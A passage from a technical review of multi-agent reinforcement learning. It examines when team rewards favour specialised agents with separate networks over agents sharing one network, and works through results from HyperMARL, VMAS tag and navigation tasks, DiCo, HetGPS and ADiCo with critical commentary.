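Kuba and colleagues allow the shared policy to use chance and still find an enormous loss. In their game, an even number n of agents each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the first half of the agents all choose one number and the second half all choose the other, and nothing otherwise. Agents with separate policies can always earn 1. If every agent chooses 1 with the same probability p, each of the two winning outcomes has probability p^(n/2)·(1 − p)^(n/2), which is highest at p = 0.5. The best shared policy therefore earns

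2/2ⁿ

This halves with every agent added. But the reward depends on which agents choose which number. With four agents, the team earns nothing if agents 1 and 3 choose 0 while agents 2 and 4 choose 1, although that is an even split too. Such rewards fall outside the theory of aggregators, which requires that swapping two agents never changes the result.

If any even split counted, the agents would be interchangeable again and a shared policy would lose far less:

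| Agents | First half against second half | Any even split over two tasks | One agent on each of n tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.094 |
| 8 | 0.0078 | 0.273 | 0.0024 |
| 16 | 0.00003 | 0.196 | 0.000001 |

The second column gives Kuba and colleagues' result, and the other two give the chances of success when interchangeable agents choose at random. With two tasks and no fixed places, sixteen agents still succeed about one time in five. In the last column, the chance falls sharply even with interchangeable agents, because the number of roles grows with the team. The example therefore fairly represents the harm of sharing a network in teams where each agent must fill a particular role or nearly every agent needs a role of its own, but it exaggerates that harm when many agents have to divide themselves among a few tasks.

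### Games that pay for differing or for agreeing

Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024) tested the two opposing demands more directly in *HyperMARL*. Their Specialisation Game rewards agents for choosing different actions, and their Synchronisation Game rewards them for choosing the same one. In the version below, each episode lasted 10 steps and the agents could observe everyone's previous actions, so these are short repeated games rather than one-step games. The agents learned with REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods for making rewarded actions more likely.

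They compared separate networks, a shared network, and a shared network that also received each agent's identity as an input. The scores are averages over 10 seeds:

| Agents | Specialisation: separate | Shared | Shared with identity | Synchronisation: separate | Shared | Shared with identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
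| 8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

In the Synchronisation Game, the shared network scores perfectly at every team size, while separate networks' scores fall from 0.83 with two agents to 0.07 with sixteen. Eight separate networks had the same difficulty under (max, min), with a different algorithm and game.

The Specialisation Game seems to show the reverse, but chance again complicates the comparison. The shared network scores 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. A team would earn these scores if all its agents always chose the same action and its reward were the share of available actions chosen by at least one agent. That reward is (mean, max) with indivisible effort. If the game uses this reward and has as many actions as agents, agents choosing uniformly at random would score 0.75, 0.68, 0.66 and 0.64.

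Separate networks clearly beat random choice with two agents, but with sixteen they score 0.64 ± 0.01, which is no better than random. Sixteen untrained networks, each with its own most probable action, could have done as well. If so, the tenfold advantage over the shared network would have little to do with learning to specialise. It would arise because separate networks differ from the start, whereas identical agents that observe the same history and take their most probable action must all act the same way.

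### When knowing one's identity doesn't help

A shared network given each agent's identity as input scored 0.13 in the Specialisation Game with sixteen agents, far below random choice if the reward is as described above. It scored 0.55 in the Synchronisation Game, which the plain shared network solved perfectly. Yet a large enough network with identity inputs can represent a suitable rule for each game. It could learn "agent 1 takes action 1, agent 2 takes action 2" in the Specialisation Game and ignore the identities in the Synchronisation Game.

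Tessera and colleagues attribute the first failure to gradient conflict. Each agent's experience yields a gradient, a list of changes to the network's weights that would most improve the reward for that agent's choices. When two agents receive the same observation but need different actions, their gradients can push the same weights in opposite directions.

A simplified single-layer network shows how this happens. Suppose the sum of its weighted inputs gives the strength of the preference for action A over action B. Two agents receive the same observation, which has 16 inputs equal to 1, and each agent also has its own identity input equal to 1. Agent 1 should choose A and agent 2 should choose B. Agent 1's gradient raises the weights of the 16 shared inputs and of its identity input, while agent 2's gradient lowers the same 16 weights and the weight of its own identity input.

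The cosine similarity of two gradients is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If the two agents' gradients are equally large, the similarity here is −16/17, or about −0.94. Without the observation, the agents have no active weights in common, so the similarity is 0.

The opposing changes do not cancel exactly, because each gradient is estimated from a limited number of noisy games. The remainder shifts both agents' preferences in the same direction through 16 inputs at once, while only one input per agent separates them. If the changes did cancel exactly, they would do no harm, because the identity weights would still move the agents apart.

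To test the explanation, Tessera and colleagues removed the observations and gave the shared network only each agent's identity. This network did better than the full version in the Specialisation Game at every team size. The agents' gradients were nearly at right angles to each other, whereas with observations they had pointed in partly opposite directions. Removing the observations also removes many inputs that the best plan doesn't need, which could have helped by itself. But the improvement appeared even with four or fewer agents, when there is little to observe, so the smaller input is unlikely to be the only reason for it.

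Most tasks can't be solved without observations, so *HyperMARL* keeps them but separates them from the agent's identity. It does this with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. The hypernetwork receives only the agent's identity and produces that agent's policy network, which receives only the observation. All agents train the same hypernetwork, so they still share what they learn.

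The gradient for the hypernetwork's weights is then a sum over agents of two factors:

J₁Z₁ + J₂Z₂ + … + J_N Z_N

Zᵢ is the average change to agent i's policy network, computed from that agent's experience. Jᵢ converts this into changes to the hypernetwork, and depends only on the agent's identity and the hypernetwork's current weights. The noise in an agent's observations is therefore averaged within that agent's own term before the terms are combined. The agents' updates can still conflict because they all change the same hypernetwork, but in the Specialisation Game they conflicted less, and the agents scored higher, than with an ordinary identity input.

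The simplest hypernetwork gives each agent its own separate row of weights, which amounts to training separate networks. Larger hypernetworks share more between agents but have more weights to train. In the food-gathering task Dispersion, hypernetworks earned about as much reward as separate networks and produced similarly diverse behaviour, while agents using a shared network with an ordinary identity input struggled to specialise. The level-based foraging results of Papoudakis and colleagues showed that an identity input isn't always a handicap.

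## Learning experiments with simulated robots and players

In the one-step games, agents chose their rows of the effort table directly. Robots must move to produce effort, and the team receives a reward at every step, even before any robot has arrived anywhere. Amir and colleagues tested whether their predictions still hold here in three tasks: a navigation task called Multi-goal-capture, a game of tag and a football drill. All three run in VMAS, a simulator for groups of agents moving on a plane, and the agents again learned with MAPPO. The results for navigation and two-against-two tag come from nine random seeds, with 30 million training steps each.

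### Two robots and two goals

In Multi-goal-capture, each robot observes where the goals are relative to itself and can push itself in any direction. Its effort comes from the rescaled distances described earlier. With two goals, a robot's effort on one goal is simply its distance to the other goal divided by the sum of both distances. These are the measured gains, with the standard deviation across seeds after the ± sign:

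| | T = min | T = mean | T = max |
|---|---|---|---|
| U = min | 0.00 ± 0.02 | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.03 |
| U = mean | −0.03 ± 0.01 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.12 ± 0.09 |
| U = max | −0.08 ± 0.06 | −0.07 ± 0.08 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |

The gain is clearly positive only under (min, max) and (mean, max), where the theory predicts a gain for divisible effort. The standard error of an average over nine runs is about a third of the standard deviation, so even the noisier of these two gains, 0.12, is four standard errors above zero.

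Both gains are well below the theoretical 0.5. That figure compares robots that are on different goals the whole time with robots whose rows never differ. Under (mean, max), a short calculation shows how close the robots came to this. If they have efforts a and b on the first goal, the reward is

0.5 + |a − b|/2

so it depends only on how differently the two robots divide their effort. If the published gains are averages per step, as their size suggests, a gain of 0.12 means that |a − b| was on average 0.24 larger with separate networks than with a shared one. Travel time explains part of the shortfall, because a robot that is still on its way has a less extreme row than one that has arrived.

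Under (mean, min), the reward is instead 0.5 − |a − b|/2, so the gain of −0.03 means that robots with separate networks had rows about 0.06 further apart than robots with a shared network. This loss is small but consistent across seeds.

### Stopping midway, or going to the nearer goal

Under (min, max), robots that must behave alike do best by staying equally far from both goals, which earns 0.5. Amir and colleagues show an example run in which the shared-network robots steered to the midpoint between the goals along almost overlapping paths. The robots with separate networks took one goal each.

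The gain is larger under (min, max) than under (mean, max), although theory gives 0.5 for both. Amir and colleagues suggest that this is because only one uniform policy is best under (min, max), going to the midpoint, and shared-network teams seldom find it, whereas many uniform policies are equally good under (mean, max). The explanation holds for (mean, max), where two robots with the same row earn 0.5 wherever they are. But the midpoint is not the only good place under (min, max), because a robot has the row (0.5, 0.5) anywhere on the line of points equally far from both goals. The example run also shows a shared-network team finding the midpoint, so it doesn't support the claim that such teams rarely do.

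Another possible explanation applies if the robots start in different places. A shared network can then learn the rule "go to the nearer goal", which sends two robots to different goals up to half the time. Once the robots arrive, this rule earns up to 0.75 on average under (mean, max), compared with 0.5 for staying together. Under (min, max), it earns at most 0.5, no more than waiting in the middle. Sharing a network would then reduce the reward less under (mean, max) than under (min, max). The published averages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

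The robots with separate networks did something odd in the example run. They didn't head straight for their goals but first swung further apart than they needed to. Amir and colleagues attribute this to a reward that encourages as much diversity as possible. The effort formula provides a more specific reason. Suppose the goals are 2 units apart and a robot is 2 units from the midpoint, equally far from both. It can move 0.5 units in one of three directions:

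| Direction | Effort on the left goal |
|---|---|
| Towards the midpoint | 0.500 |
| Straight towards the left goal | 0.532 |
| Left, parallel to the line between the goals | 0.548 |

Effort depends on the ratio of the two distances, so a robot can raise its effort towards the left goal by moving away from the right one as well as by approaching the left one. From this starting point, moving sideways raises the effort fastest. A reward based on distance to the nearest robot, as in simple_spread, would favour the straight path. How a designer converts distances into effort can therefore change how robots move even when it doesn't change where they should end up.

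### Why separate networks can lose

The negative gains under (max, min) and (max, mean) come from rewards that are highest when both robots go to the same goal. Amir and colleagues attribute these negative gains to too little training, as they do in the one-step games.

Two robots at different goals can take time to agree on one. Under (max, mean) they earn 0.5, and either could raise the reward by moving towards the other's goal. If both do so at the same rate, the mean effort on each goal, and therefore the reward, stays at 0.5. Under (max, min) they start from 0, and moving towards each other raises the reward only until they meet in the middle, where they earn 0.5. They must then settle on the same goal to earn 1. If the robots share a network that favours one goal, both go there.

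### Two chasers and two escapees

In the game of tag, two learning chasers pursue two escapees, which follow fixed rules, across a field with randomly placed obstacles. A chaser's effort on an escapee is 1 if it has caught that escapee by the current step and 0 otherwise. The team therefore receives no reward until a chaser has caught an escapee, and under (min, max) it receives none until the chasers have caught both.

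A chaser can't half-catch an escapee, so the predictions for indivisible effort apply. They differ from those for navigation in one useful respect: (min, mean) should now have a gain too. This was the result:

| (U, T) | One-step theory | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| (min, max) | 1 | 3.47 ± 0.23 |
| (min, mean) | 0.5 | 1.68 ± 0.24 |
| (mean, max) | 0.5 | 0.36 ± 1.44 |

None of the six pairs with a theoretical gain of zero had a measured gain above 0.01.

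The (min, mean) pair had a gain of about zero in navigation, where a robot could stand between the goals and serve both equally, but a clear gain in tag, where no similar compromise is possible. This difference is some of the best evidence in these experiments that the gains don't just reflect a general tendency for separate networks to do better.

Gains above 1 can't be one-step rewards on the theory's scale, so they must come from adding up or rescaling rewards over an episode. This makes their absolute size hard to interpret, but their ratio is still informative. If a different chaser catches each escapee, the team earns 1 per step under (min, max) and 0.5 under (min, mean), because the mean counts the chaser that did not make the catch as a zero. The measured gains are 1.68 under (min, mean) and 3.47 under (min, max), a ratio of 0.48, which is close to 0.5.

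The evidence for (mean, max) is weak. The average gain of 0.36 is less than one standard error (about 0.48) above zero. Separate networks must have done worse than a shared one in at least one of the nine runs, because nine gains with this average can't have a standard deviation of 1.44 unless at least one is negative. Amir and colleagues count this pair as a success because its gain is positive and much larger than those of the pairs that should have no gain. That comparison shows that the average was higher in these runs, but not that it would be positive in another nine.

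The outer rule may be part of the reason. Under (mean, max), catching one escapee gives half the full reward, so two chasers that hunt together get some reward early on.

Tag also departs from the theory in a way that affects the size of the gains. If a catch stays on record, as the definition of effort implies, a chaser that catches one escapee and then the other has the row (1, 1), which adds up to 2, although the theory gives each agent a budget of 1. A single chaser could then earn the full (min, max) reward, given enough time. Splitting up helps the team catch both escapees sooner, but it is no longer the only way to catch them. The theoretical gain of 1 assumes that a uniform team earns nothing, so it applies to a stricter game than the one the agents played.

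### Eight chasers and three escapees

Amir and colleagues also ran a larger game with eight chasers, three escapees and episodes of 1,000 steps, more than twice as long as in their other experiments. Training still took 30 million steps in total. Because of the computation required, they tested only five reward pairs: two that should have a positive gain and three controls whose measured gain they expected to be zero or negative.

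| (U, T), as labelled | One-step theory | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| (min, max) | 1 | 1.243 ± 0.615 |
| (min, mean) | 0.25 | 0.112 ± 0.084 |
| (mean, mean) | 0 | −0.196 ± 0.053 |
| (mean, max) | 0.67 | −0.990 ± 1.025 |
| (max, max) | 0 | −3.709 ± 2.491 |

The (mean, max) row appears among the controls, but the theory predicts a gain of 2/3 for this pair, because eight chasers who spread out can cover all three escapees while a uniform team covers one. If the label is right, the pair should not have been a control, and the measured gain has the opposite sign to the prediction. The label could instead be a mistake for (max, mean), which has a theoretical gain of zero and would make a sensible control. This remains unresolved, so the result can't count as support for the theory, and it may count against it.

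Under (max, max), the theory predicts no difference between specialised and uniform teams, since the team only needs one chaser to catch one escapee. Separate networks nevertheless earned 3.7 less reward than a shared network, a loss three times as large as the gain under (min, max). This doesn't contradict the theory, which is about the best possible teams and not about how fast they learn. But the control passes whenever the gain is zero or below, so a pass doesn't show how much reward separate networks lose.

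One likely cause is that each separate network learns from only one chaser's experience, while a shared network learns from all eight. Under (max, max), all eight chasers also receive the same reward when any one of them makes a catch, so the other seven networks are rewarded for whatever their chasers were doing at the time.

Amir and colleagues warn that measured gains may diverge from the theory as teams grow or tasks become harder, which they attribute to limitations of the learning methods. That is a fair defence of the theorems, but for someone deciding whether to train eight separate networks, the performance lost in learning matters as much as the performance gained by specialising.

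### A football drill

The football drill tests what happens when the team's total reward is the sum of an aggregator reward, which has the (U, T) structure, and a second part that does not. Two learning players face an opponent. One has to score while the other blocks the opponent, and the effort table describes how the players divide their effort between the ball and the opponent.

The two pairs that should favour specialists, (min, max) and (mean, max), had measured gains of 1.76 ± 0.72 and 1.18 ± 0.11. The controls used the same drill, and their gains were close to zero. If separate networks did better simply because attacking and defending are different jobs, they would also have done better under the control rewards.

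The theorems don't cover such a sum. Suppose the (U, T) part gives specialists 0.5 more reward than a uniform team, but another part gives the players 1 for staying together. The uniform team then gets more reward overall, even though the aggregators still favour specialists. Amir and colleagues make no formal claim about mixed rewards and recommend the curvature test only as a first look at the part it applies to. The drill shows that the test can work for a mixed reward, but a designer would still have to check how large the other part is and which kind of team it favours.

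### When robots can see each other

In all these comparisons, the shared-network team is at a disadvantage only if its members can't work out who should do what. In the range-sensor test by Amir and colleagues, for example, the measured gain disappeared once the robots could sense far enough. The test used Multi-goal-capture under (min, max), the reward with the largest gain in that task, with sensing radii of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.35 and four seeds.

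A single shared rule can produce this effect. Suppose two robots are slightly apart near the midpoint, and each can sense which side the other is on. The rule "go to the goal on the side away from your partner" sends the left robot left and the right robot right. Without that sensor, the two robots have nearly the same observations, so a network that maps similar observations to similar actions will move them in the same direction.

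The theoretical gain was still 0.5 when the measured gain disappeared. A measured gain of zero can therefore mean either that the reward does not favour roles, as under (mean, mean), or that it favours them strongly but a shared network can produce them. We can distinguish the two cases by looking at what the agents do or at the rows of the effort table, but not from the difference in reward between network types.

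Most practical tasks lie somewhere between the one-step games, where agents observed nothing, and a team whose members can all see one another.

### Observations and rewards in StarCraft

A study from July 2026 varied the observations and the reward in SMACv2, a benchmark in which two teams of units fight in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each side had five units from the game's Protoss faction, and the learning side used MAPPO. Agents observed the units' types in only half of the conditions. They received either a shared team reward or individual rewards for the damage each contributed.

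The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict a unit's type from the networks' internal activity. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. They also calculated the activity's effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which it varies, and divided it by the number of agents. To measure how differently the agents choose their actions, they calculated the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between pairs of agents.

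| Unit type visible | Team reward | Individual reward |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 0.75 ± 0.05 | 0.73 ± 0.05 |
| Effective rank per agent | 0.31 ± 0.03 | 0.29 ± 0.02 |
| Difference between action choices | 1.07 ± 0.20 | 1.23 ± 0.06 |

The choice of reward made almost no difference to the internal measures. Hiding the unit type lowered the probe's accuracy to 0.49 under both rewards, removing more than half of its advantage over guessing. Agents' behaviour varied somewhat more from one agent to another under individual rewards, but the difference of 0.16 is smaller than the standard deviation under team rewards, so this is at most a tendency.

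These results are not evidence against the curvature theory, because the study changed who receives the reward, while the theory concerns how one team reward combines everyone's efforts. The units also differ in their abilities, which gives them a reason to behave differently under almost any reward. The study does show a problem with measuring roles, since a network's activity may reveal an agent's role because the agent could observe that role all along. To show that a reward created the roles, an experiment has to hold the observations constant, as the comparisons between (U, T) pairs do within each task.

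### Roles that agents don't find by themselves

In the experiments so far, agents could become as different from one another as their networks allowed. In 2024, Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok instead used a method called Diversity Control (DiCo) to fix how different the agents must be, without changing the reward.

DiCo needs a number for "how different", and uses System Neural Diversity (SND). An agent's policy here gives a bell curve of possible actions for each observation. To compare two agents, one presents both with the same observation and calculates the Wasserstein distance between their curves, which measures how far one would have to shift probability to turn one curve into the other. For a one-dimensional action with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the distance is

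√((m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²)

SND is the average of this distance over many observations and all pairs of agents, so it can change even when the number of roles stays the same. Two agents at a distance of 1 have an SND of 1, but if a third agent copies one of them, the three pairwise distances are 1, 1 and 0, and the SND drops to 0.67. The scale of SND also depends on the actions available in a task, so a value of 0.3 in one game isn't comparable to 0.3 in another.

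To control this number, DiCo splits each policy into a part that all agents share and a part of the agent's own. For an observation o, agent i's average action is

m(o) + s·δᵢ(o)

where m comes from the shared network, δᵢ is the agent's personal deviation and s is a scaling factor that is the same for everyone. If all agents have the same standard deviation, the distance between agents i and j is s times the distance between δᵢ(o) and δⱼ(o), because the shared part cancels. The SND of the whole team is therefore s times the SND of the unscaled deviations. To obtain a target value, DiCo divides the target by that unscaled SND and uses the result as s. If the deviations alone have an SND of 0.3 and the target is 0.6, every deviation doubles. With a target of zero, the personal parts vanish and all agents follow the shared policy.

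The learning algorithm still decides how agents differ and in which situations. This is an advantage over the common practice of giving agents a bonus for being different, which changes the reward they try to maximise. Because SND is an average, agents in a team with a target of 0.3 could differ by 0.6 in half of the situations they meet and act identically in the rest.

In Dispersion, the food-gathering task, agents with separate networks sometimes chased the same particle. Forcing the agents to be more diverse helped by pushing them apart.

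In Tag, a chasing game, agents without a constraint settled at an SND of about 0.3. When DiCo forced a value of 0.6, they earned almost twice as much reward. The reward function was the same in both cases, and the unconstrained agents could have reached 0.6 by themselves, but they settled on a plan far from the best available. A reward can thus favour roles that the agents never find, for instance because small steps towards a division of labour bring no improvement until their behaviour differs enough.

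Forcing diversity is not a safe default, since it lowered the reward when two agents had to reach the same goal. But the Tag result suggests that the gain measured by training separate networks may be much smaller than the gain specialising could bring, because it reflects only what the agents managed to learn. The uncertain gain of 0.36 under (mean, max) in two-against-two tag might reflect a weak incentive, or chasers that often failed to divide the escapees between them. Training the same game at several fixed levels of SND would help to tell these apart. If more diverse chasers earned clearly more reward, the incentive was there and the original chasers had not learned to exploit it.

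## Letting an algorithm choose the reward or the amount of diversity

In the experiments so far, researchers picked a reward and then measured how much more of it agents earned with separate networks than with a shared one. Amir and colleagues built an algorithm, Heterogeneity Gain Parameter Search (HetGPS), that instead adjusts the reward to make this difference as large as possible. A method from October 2026 keeps the reward fixed and adjusts how different the agents are.

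### A search for the largest gap between two teams

HetGPS needs a reward with adjustable parameters, such as the two temperatures of a soft-max reward. It then repeats four steps:

1. A team with a shared network and a team with separate networks both act in the environment under the current reward.
2. The algorithm subtracts the first team's return from the second's, which gives the measured gain.
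3. It calculates how the gain would respond to a small change in each reward parameter, and moves the parameters in the direction that raises it.
4. Both teams train on the experience they have just collected, using MAPPO.

The algorithm can update the reward less often than it trains the agents, or alternate between longer blocks of reward updates and agent training. Reversing the direction in step 3 makes the algorithm search for rewards with a small gain.

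Step 3 treats the teams' policies as fixed, although they will adapt once the reward changes. This is harmless if both teams are already doing as well as they can, because a small change of policy then has almost no effect on the return (the envelope theorem). For half-trained teams it is only an approximation. Amir and colleagues have not proved that the search converges and say that it might oscillate in some settings, though they did not observe this.

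Amir and colleagues compute the gradient by differentiating through the whole episode in VMAS, whose physics is differentiable. Reward parameters don't require this. With fixed policies, a new temperature changes the robots' score but not their movements, so a record of the effort tables would be enough. Differentiable physics matters if the search adjusts something physical, such as the position of an obstacle. HetGPS allows this, but they used it only on rewards.

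For simulators that can't be differentiated, they suggest choosing the environment's parameters by evolutionary search or reinforcement learning, but they tested neither. Srivastava (2026), in *Environment Parameter Gradient Theorem for Co-Design in Reinforcement Learning*, may offer another way. The theorem gives the gradient of the return with respect to parameters that affect both costs and physics, and the accompanying algorithm needs no model of the environment. Srivastava used it to place aerial relays and route messages between them. HetGPS would need two such gradients, one for each team.

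Amir and colleagues estimate that training with the search takes about 25% longer than training under a fixed reward. Their main runs took 90 million frames, compared with 30 million for each fixed reward in the navigation experiments, so one search takes about as long as four fixed-reward runs. A designer with only two parameters to set could try a few combinations instead. The search becomes more attractive as the number of parameters grows.

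### What the search found

Amir and colleagues ran HetGPS on Multi-goal-capture, the task in which robots drive to goals, with 13 random seeds for each of two reward families. In the soft-max family, both temperatures started at 0, so both rules began as a mean. In the power-sum family, both powers started at 1, so both rules began as a plain sum. The researchers limited the powers to between 0.3 and 6 to keep learning stable. In both families, HetGPS made the inner rule convex and the outer rule concave.

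They also started the soft-max search from the wrong side, with a concave inner rule and a convex outer rule. It recovered in all the averages they report, over three seeds:

| Training frames (millions) | 0 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner temperature t | −5 | 13.3 ± 2.2 | 18.9 ± 4.0 | 23.0 ± 5.7 |
| Outer temperature τ | 5 | −10.3 ± 1.7 | −14.6 ± 2.2 | −17.2 ± 2.4 |

Amir and colleagues describe this as convergence, but both temperatures were still changing at the end. Soft-max was already close to a max or a min at those temperatures, so further changes would hardly affect the reward. They give the same reason for the large differences between seeds in the main soft-max runs.

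### Why the temperatures move as they do

For two robots and two goals, the soft-max reward is 0.5 + d·tanh(td) + c·tanh(τc), where d measures how far the robots differ and c how far both lean towards the same goal. Its slopes are

∂R/∂t = d²/cosh²(td) and ∂R/∂τ = c²/cosh²(τc)

The function cosh is 1 at zero and larger everywhere else, so neither slope can be negative. HetGPS subtracts the shared-network team's slopes from the separate-network team's slopes. It therefore raises t if the separate-network team has the larger slope for t, and lowers τ if the shared-network team has the larger slope for τ.

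At the starting point of the main soft-max runs, every team earns 0.5 whatever it does, so the agents have nothing to learn. But the slopes for t and τ are d² and c², which can differ between untrained teams. Suppose each robot drifts until its effort is 0.7 on one goal and 0.3 on the other. Two robots with a shared network and similar observations drift towards the same goal, so c² is 0.04 and d² is 0. Two robots with separate networks drift towards the same goal half the time and different goals the other half, so c² and d² both average 0.02. The gain then has a slope of +0.02 for t and −0.02 for τ, so the first step goes in the direction the theory favours before either team has learned anything.

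The adverse start is a better test because its agents train under a reward that is highest when both robots go to the same goal. The theoretical gain is zero for every t up to 0, so it would give the search no direction. The measured gain does give it one, because the slope for t is positive as soon as the separate-network robots differ and the shared-network robots don't. Once t is positive and the separate-network robots take different goals, their c is close to 0, and any lean in the shared-network team then lowers τ.

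This also explains why the search lowered τ below 0. Amir and colleagues write that the search rediscovered the theoretically optimal reward, but going below 0 doesn't raise the theoretical gain. It raised the measured gain because real shared-network teams rarely stay exactly balanced between the goals, and a more negative τ lowers their return more for each imbalance, while the best possible return for specialists stays the same. This fits the fixed-reward runs, where the measured gain was larger under (min, max) than under (mean, max).

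In the power-sum family, the limits of 0.3 and 6 shaped the answer. With two agents and two tasks, specialists earn 2 at every setting in this table:

| Inner power | Outer power | Best uniform team | Theoretical gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.62 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.23 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 1.23 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 0.17 (outside the limits) | 1.12 | 0.88 |

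For an inner power p, the gain peaks at an outer power of 1/p. When the inner power is 6, this peak is at 1/6, below the lower limit on the outer power, so a more concave outer rule always gives a larger gain within the limits. When the outer power is 0.3, the theory predicts the same gain for all inner powers from about 3.3 to 6.

The experiments show that the search works while two teams are learning and the reward is changing, but they give less support to the curvature theory. Amir and colleagues used the theory to choose reward families in which each parameter moves one rule between concave and convex, so the search could discover little except which direction to move each parameter. They also ran the search on only one task. A family that included rewards the theory can't classify would be a harder test.

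### A large gap does not make a useful task

HetGPS searches for rewards under which one team does much better than another, but its objective doesn't measure whether people want the task done. The same is true of PAIRED, an earlier, related method that designs environments in which one agent succeeds and a second fails, to produce training tasks that are hard but solvable.

A gap can grow because specialists do better or because uniform agents do worse, and the search does not distinguish between these cases. If the parameters included a multiplier for the whole reward, the search could also widen any positive gap by raising that multiplier, without changing what the agents should do.

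Reversing the search to minimise the measured gain would take it past rewards that favour neither specialised nor uniform agents, because the gain can be negative. The search would move towards rewards under which agents with separate networks learn badly, such as (max, min).

A search can avoid these problems by scoring rewards with a fixed measure of success. In *GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026), a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, writes reward programs for families of cooperative games. The model can read the game's code, examine training records and run short trials. Each program is scored only on the original task, such as dishes delivered in the kitchen game Overcooked or battles won in SMAX, a StarCraft-like combat game, regardless of how much reward it gives during training.

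For each family, the model wrote six programs, and a fixed rule chose the one with the largest average improvement on three development scenarios. New teams then trained with that program on two scenarios the model had no access to. Compared with the games' default rewards, task returns rose by 58.2% and 52.5% in two Overcooked kitchens. The win rate rose from 27.3% to 96.1% against a larger team of marines and from 74.6% to 83.6% in ten-against-ten battles with random unit types. The default rewards may have been a weak baseline in Overcooked, because the usual set-up phases out the extra rewards during training and Urgun kept them constant.

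All agents in a team used the same actor network, so the results don't show whether the new rewards favoured specialists. The programs could also give each agent a different reward, and the theory of team rewards doesn't cover that case. The study is still an example of a search that aims to improve the result on a given task rather than widen the gap.

### Keeping the reward and tuning the agents

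The other approach starts from DiCo, which holds the agents' System Neural Diversity (SND) at a target that someone has to choose. In a navigation task with two agents, Bettini and colleagues found that a target of 1.5 made learning unstable because the agents could not act alike where they needed to.

Ordinary training can't correct a badly chosen diversity target. Büchi, Flageat and colleagues (2026), in *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the constraint in their extension of DiCo removes any part of the reward gradient that would change the overall diversity. They present this as an advantage, since the reward and the constraint never conflict. But it also means that the agents can't increase their overall diversity even when doing so would earn more reward.

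Bettini and colleagues outlined an outer loop that trains a team at one diversity target, measures its performance and then sets a new target. The designer has to specify the desired performance, and with the usual positive settings the loop raises diversity whenever performance falls below that level. This reduces performance further if all agents need to reach the same goal.

The method in Patel and Jerath (2026), *Optimizing Team Behavior via Extremum-seeking Control in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, doesn't require knowing in advance whether to raise or lower the diversity target. Adaptive Diversity Control (ADiCo) repeatedly moves the target slightly up and down and measures whether the return changes with it. In each cycle, the agents train on 60,000 frames at the current target, and ADiCo then uses their average return over 200 test episodes as the signal.

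Suppose the target is 0.5 and swings by 0.1 either way. If the return is 0.62 at a target of 0.6 and 0.58 at 0.4, the slope is 0.04/0.2 = 0.2, so the target should rise. ADiCo estimates this slope by multiplying the changes in return by the same sine wave that moves the target:

slope ≈ average of (2/a)·(change in return)·sin φ

Here a is the size of the swing and φ is its phase. Changes in return that follow the wave add up, and unrelated changes tend to cancel. A filter first removes slow trends, because returns also rise as the agents learn. Patel and Jerath acknowledge that the separation is imperfect.

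The ADiCo experiments used three agents, five seeds and 12 million training frames. In Navigation, the agents had one, two or three goals in total. In Balance, they carried a ball of mass 2, 3 or 4 on a shared platform.

| Task | SND reached by ADiCo |
|---|---|
| Navigation, one goal | near 0 |
| Navigation, two goals | about 0.8 |
| Navigation, three goals | about 1.2–1.3 |
| Balance, all three masses | low |

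The value for two goals is about two thirds of the value for three, as expected if the two agents that share a goal act alike.

ADiCo was compared with the best of nine fixed diversity targets, each needing its own training run, and with agents whose diversity was unconstrained. It earned about as much as the best fixed target in every configuration. In Balance, the unconstrained agents became more diverse as their reward fell, and their performance collapsed at mass 4. Trying nine targets takes 108 million training frames, while ADiCo takes 12 million plus up to 4 million steps of test episodes. However, ADiCo adds its own settings, including the size and speed of the swing.

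With three goals, ADiCo reached the same range from starting targets of 0, 0.5 and 1.0, but took longest from 0. This may be because the target can't go below zero, which cuts off half of the swing, and because making identical agents slightly different adds almost nothing to the reward in the soft-max example. If small differences lowered the reward in a task and large ones raised it, ADiCo could get stuck at zero, since it follows the local slope.

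ADiCo also finished three-goal episodes faster than the best fixed diversity target, which was 1.0. The final level of diversity alone probably doesn't explain the advantage, because the nine fixed targets included 1.3, close to where ADiCo ended up. Raising diversity gradually may help, or the constant small changes in the target may. Patel and Jerath tried freezing the target once it seemed to have settled, and episodes became longer. But freezing stopped both the small changes and any further rise, so this result doesn't show which mattered.

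A single diversity target for the whole team gives only coarse control. *Structured Diversity Control* (2025) redefines SND for teams made up of groups, but its experiments still fix total diversity in advance, at values from 0.3 to 0.9. Büchi and colleagues let agents change behaviour when an event occurs, such as a door opening, but they also set the diversity target beforehand. Patel and Jerath suggest combining this with ADiCo, which adapts diversity only during training.

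HetGPS creates a new task by changing what the team earns reward for, whereas ADiCo produces a team for the designer's existing task. ADiCo could also help show whether a small measured gain comes from a weak incentive or from poor learning, without a separate training run at each level of SND. However, an SND target that settled near zero would be hard to interpret, because SND is also zero for a team that divides the work through a shared policy.

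## Language-model agents trained on team and best-of-group rewards

Reinforcement learning often makes a language model's answers to the same question nearly identical. This is a problem for systems that generate many answers and keep the best one. In 2026, several groups of researchers tried to solve it by scoring answers as a group, which requires a rule for combining several contributions into one number. Others trained teams of language-model agents on a shared reward.

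### The best answer under several reward functions

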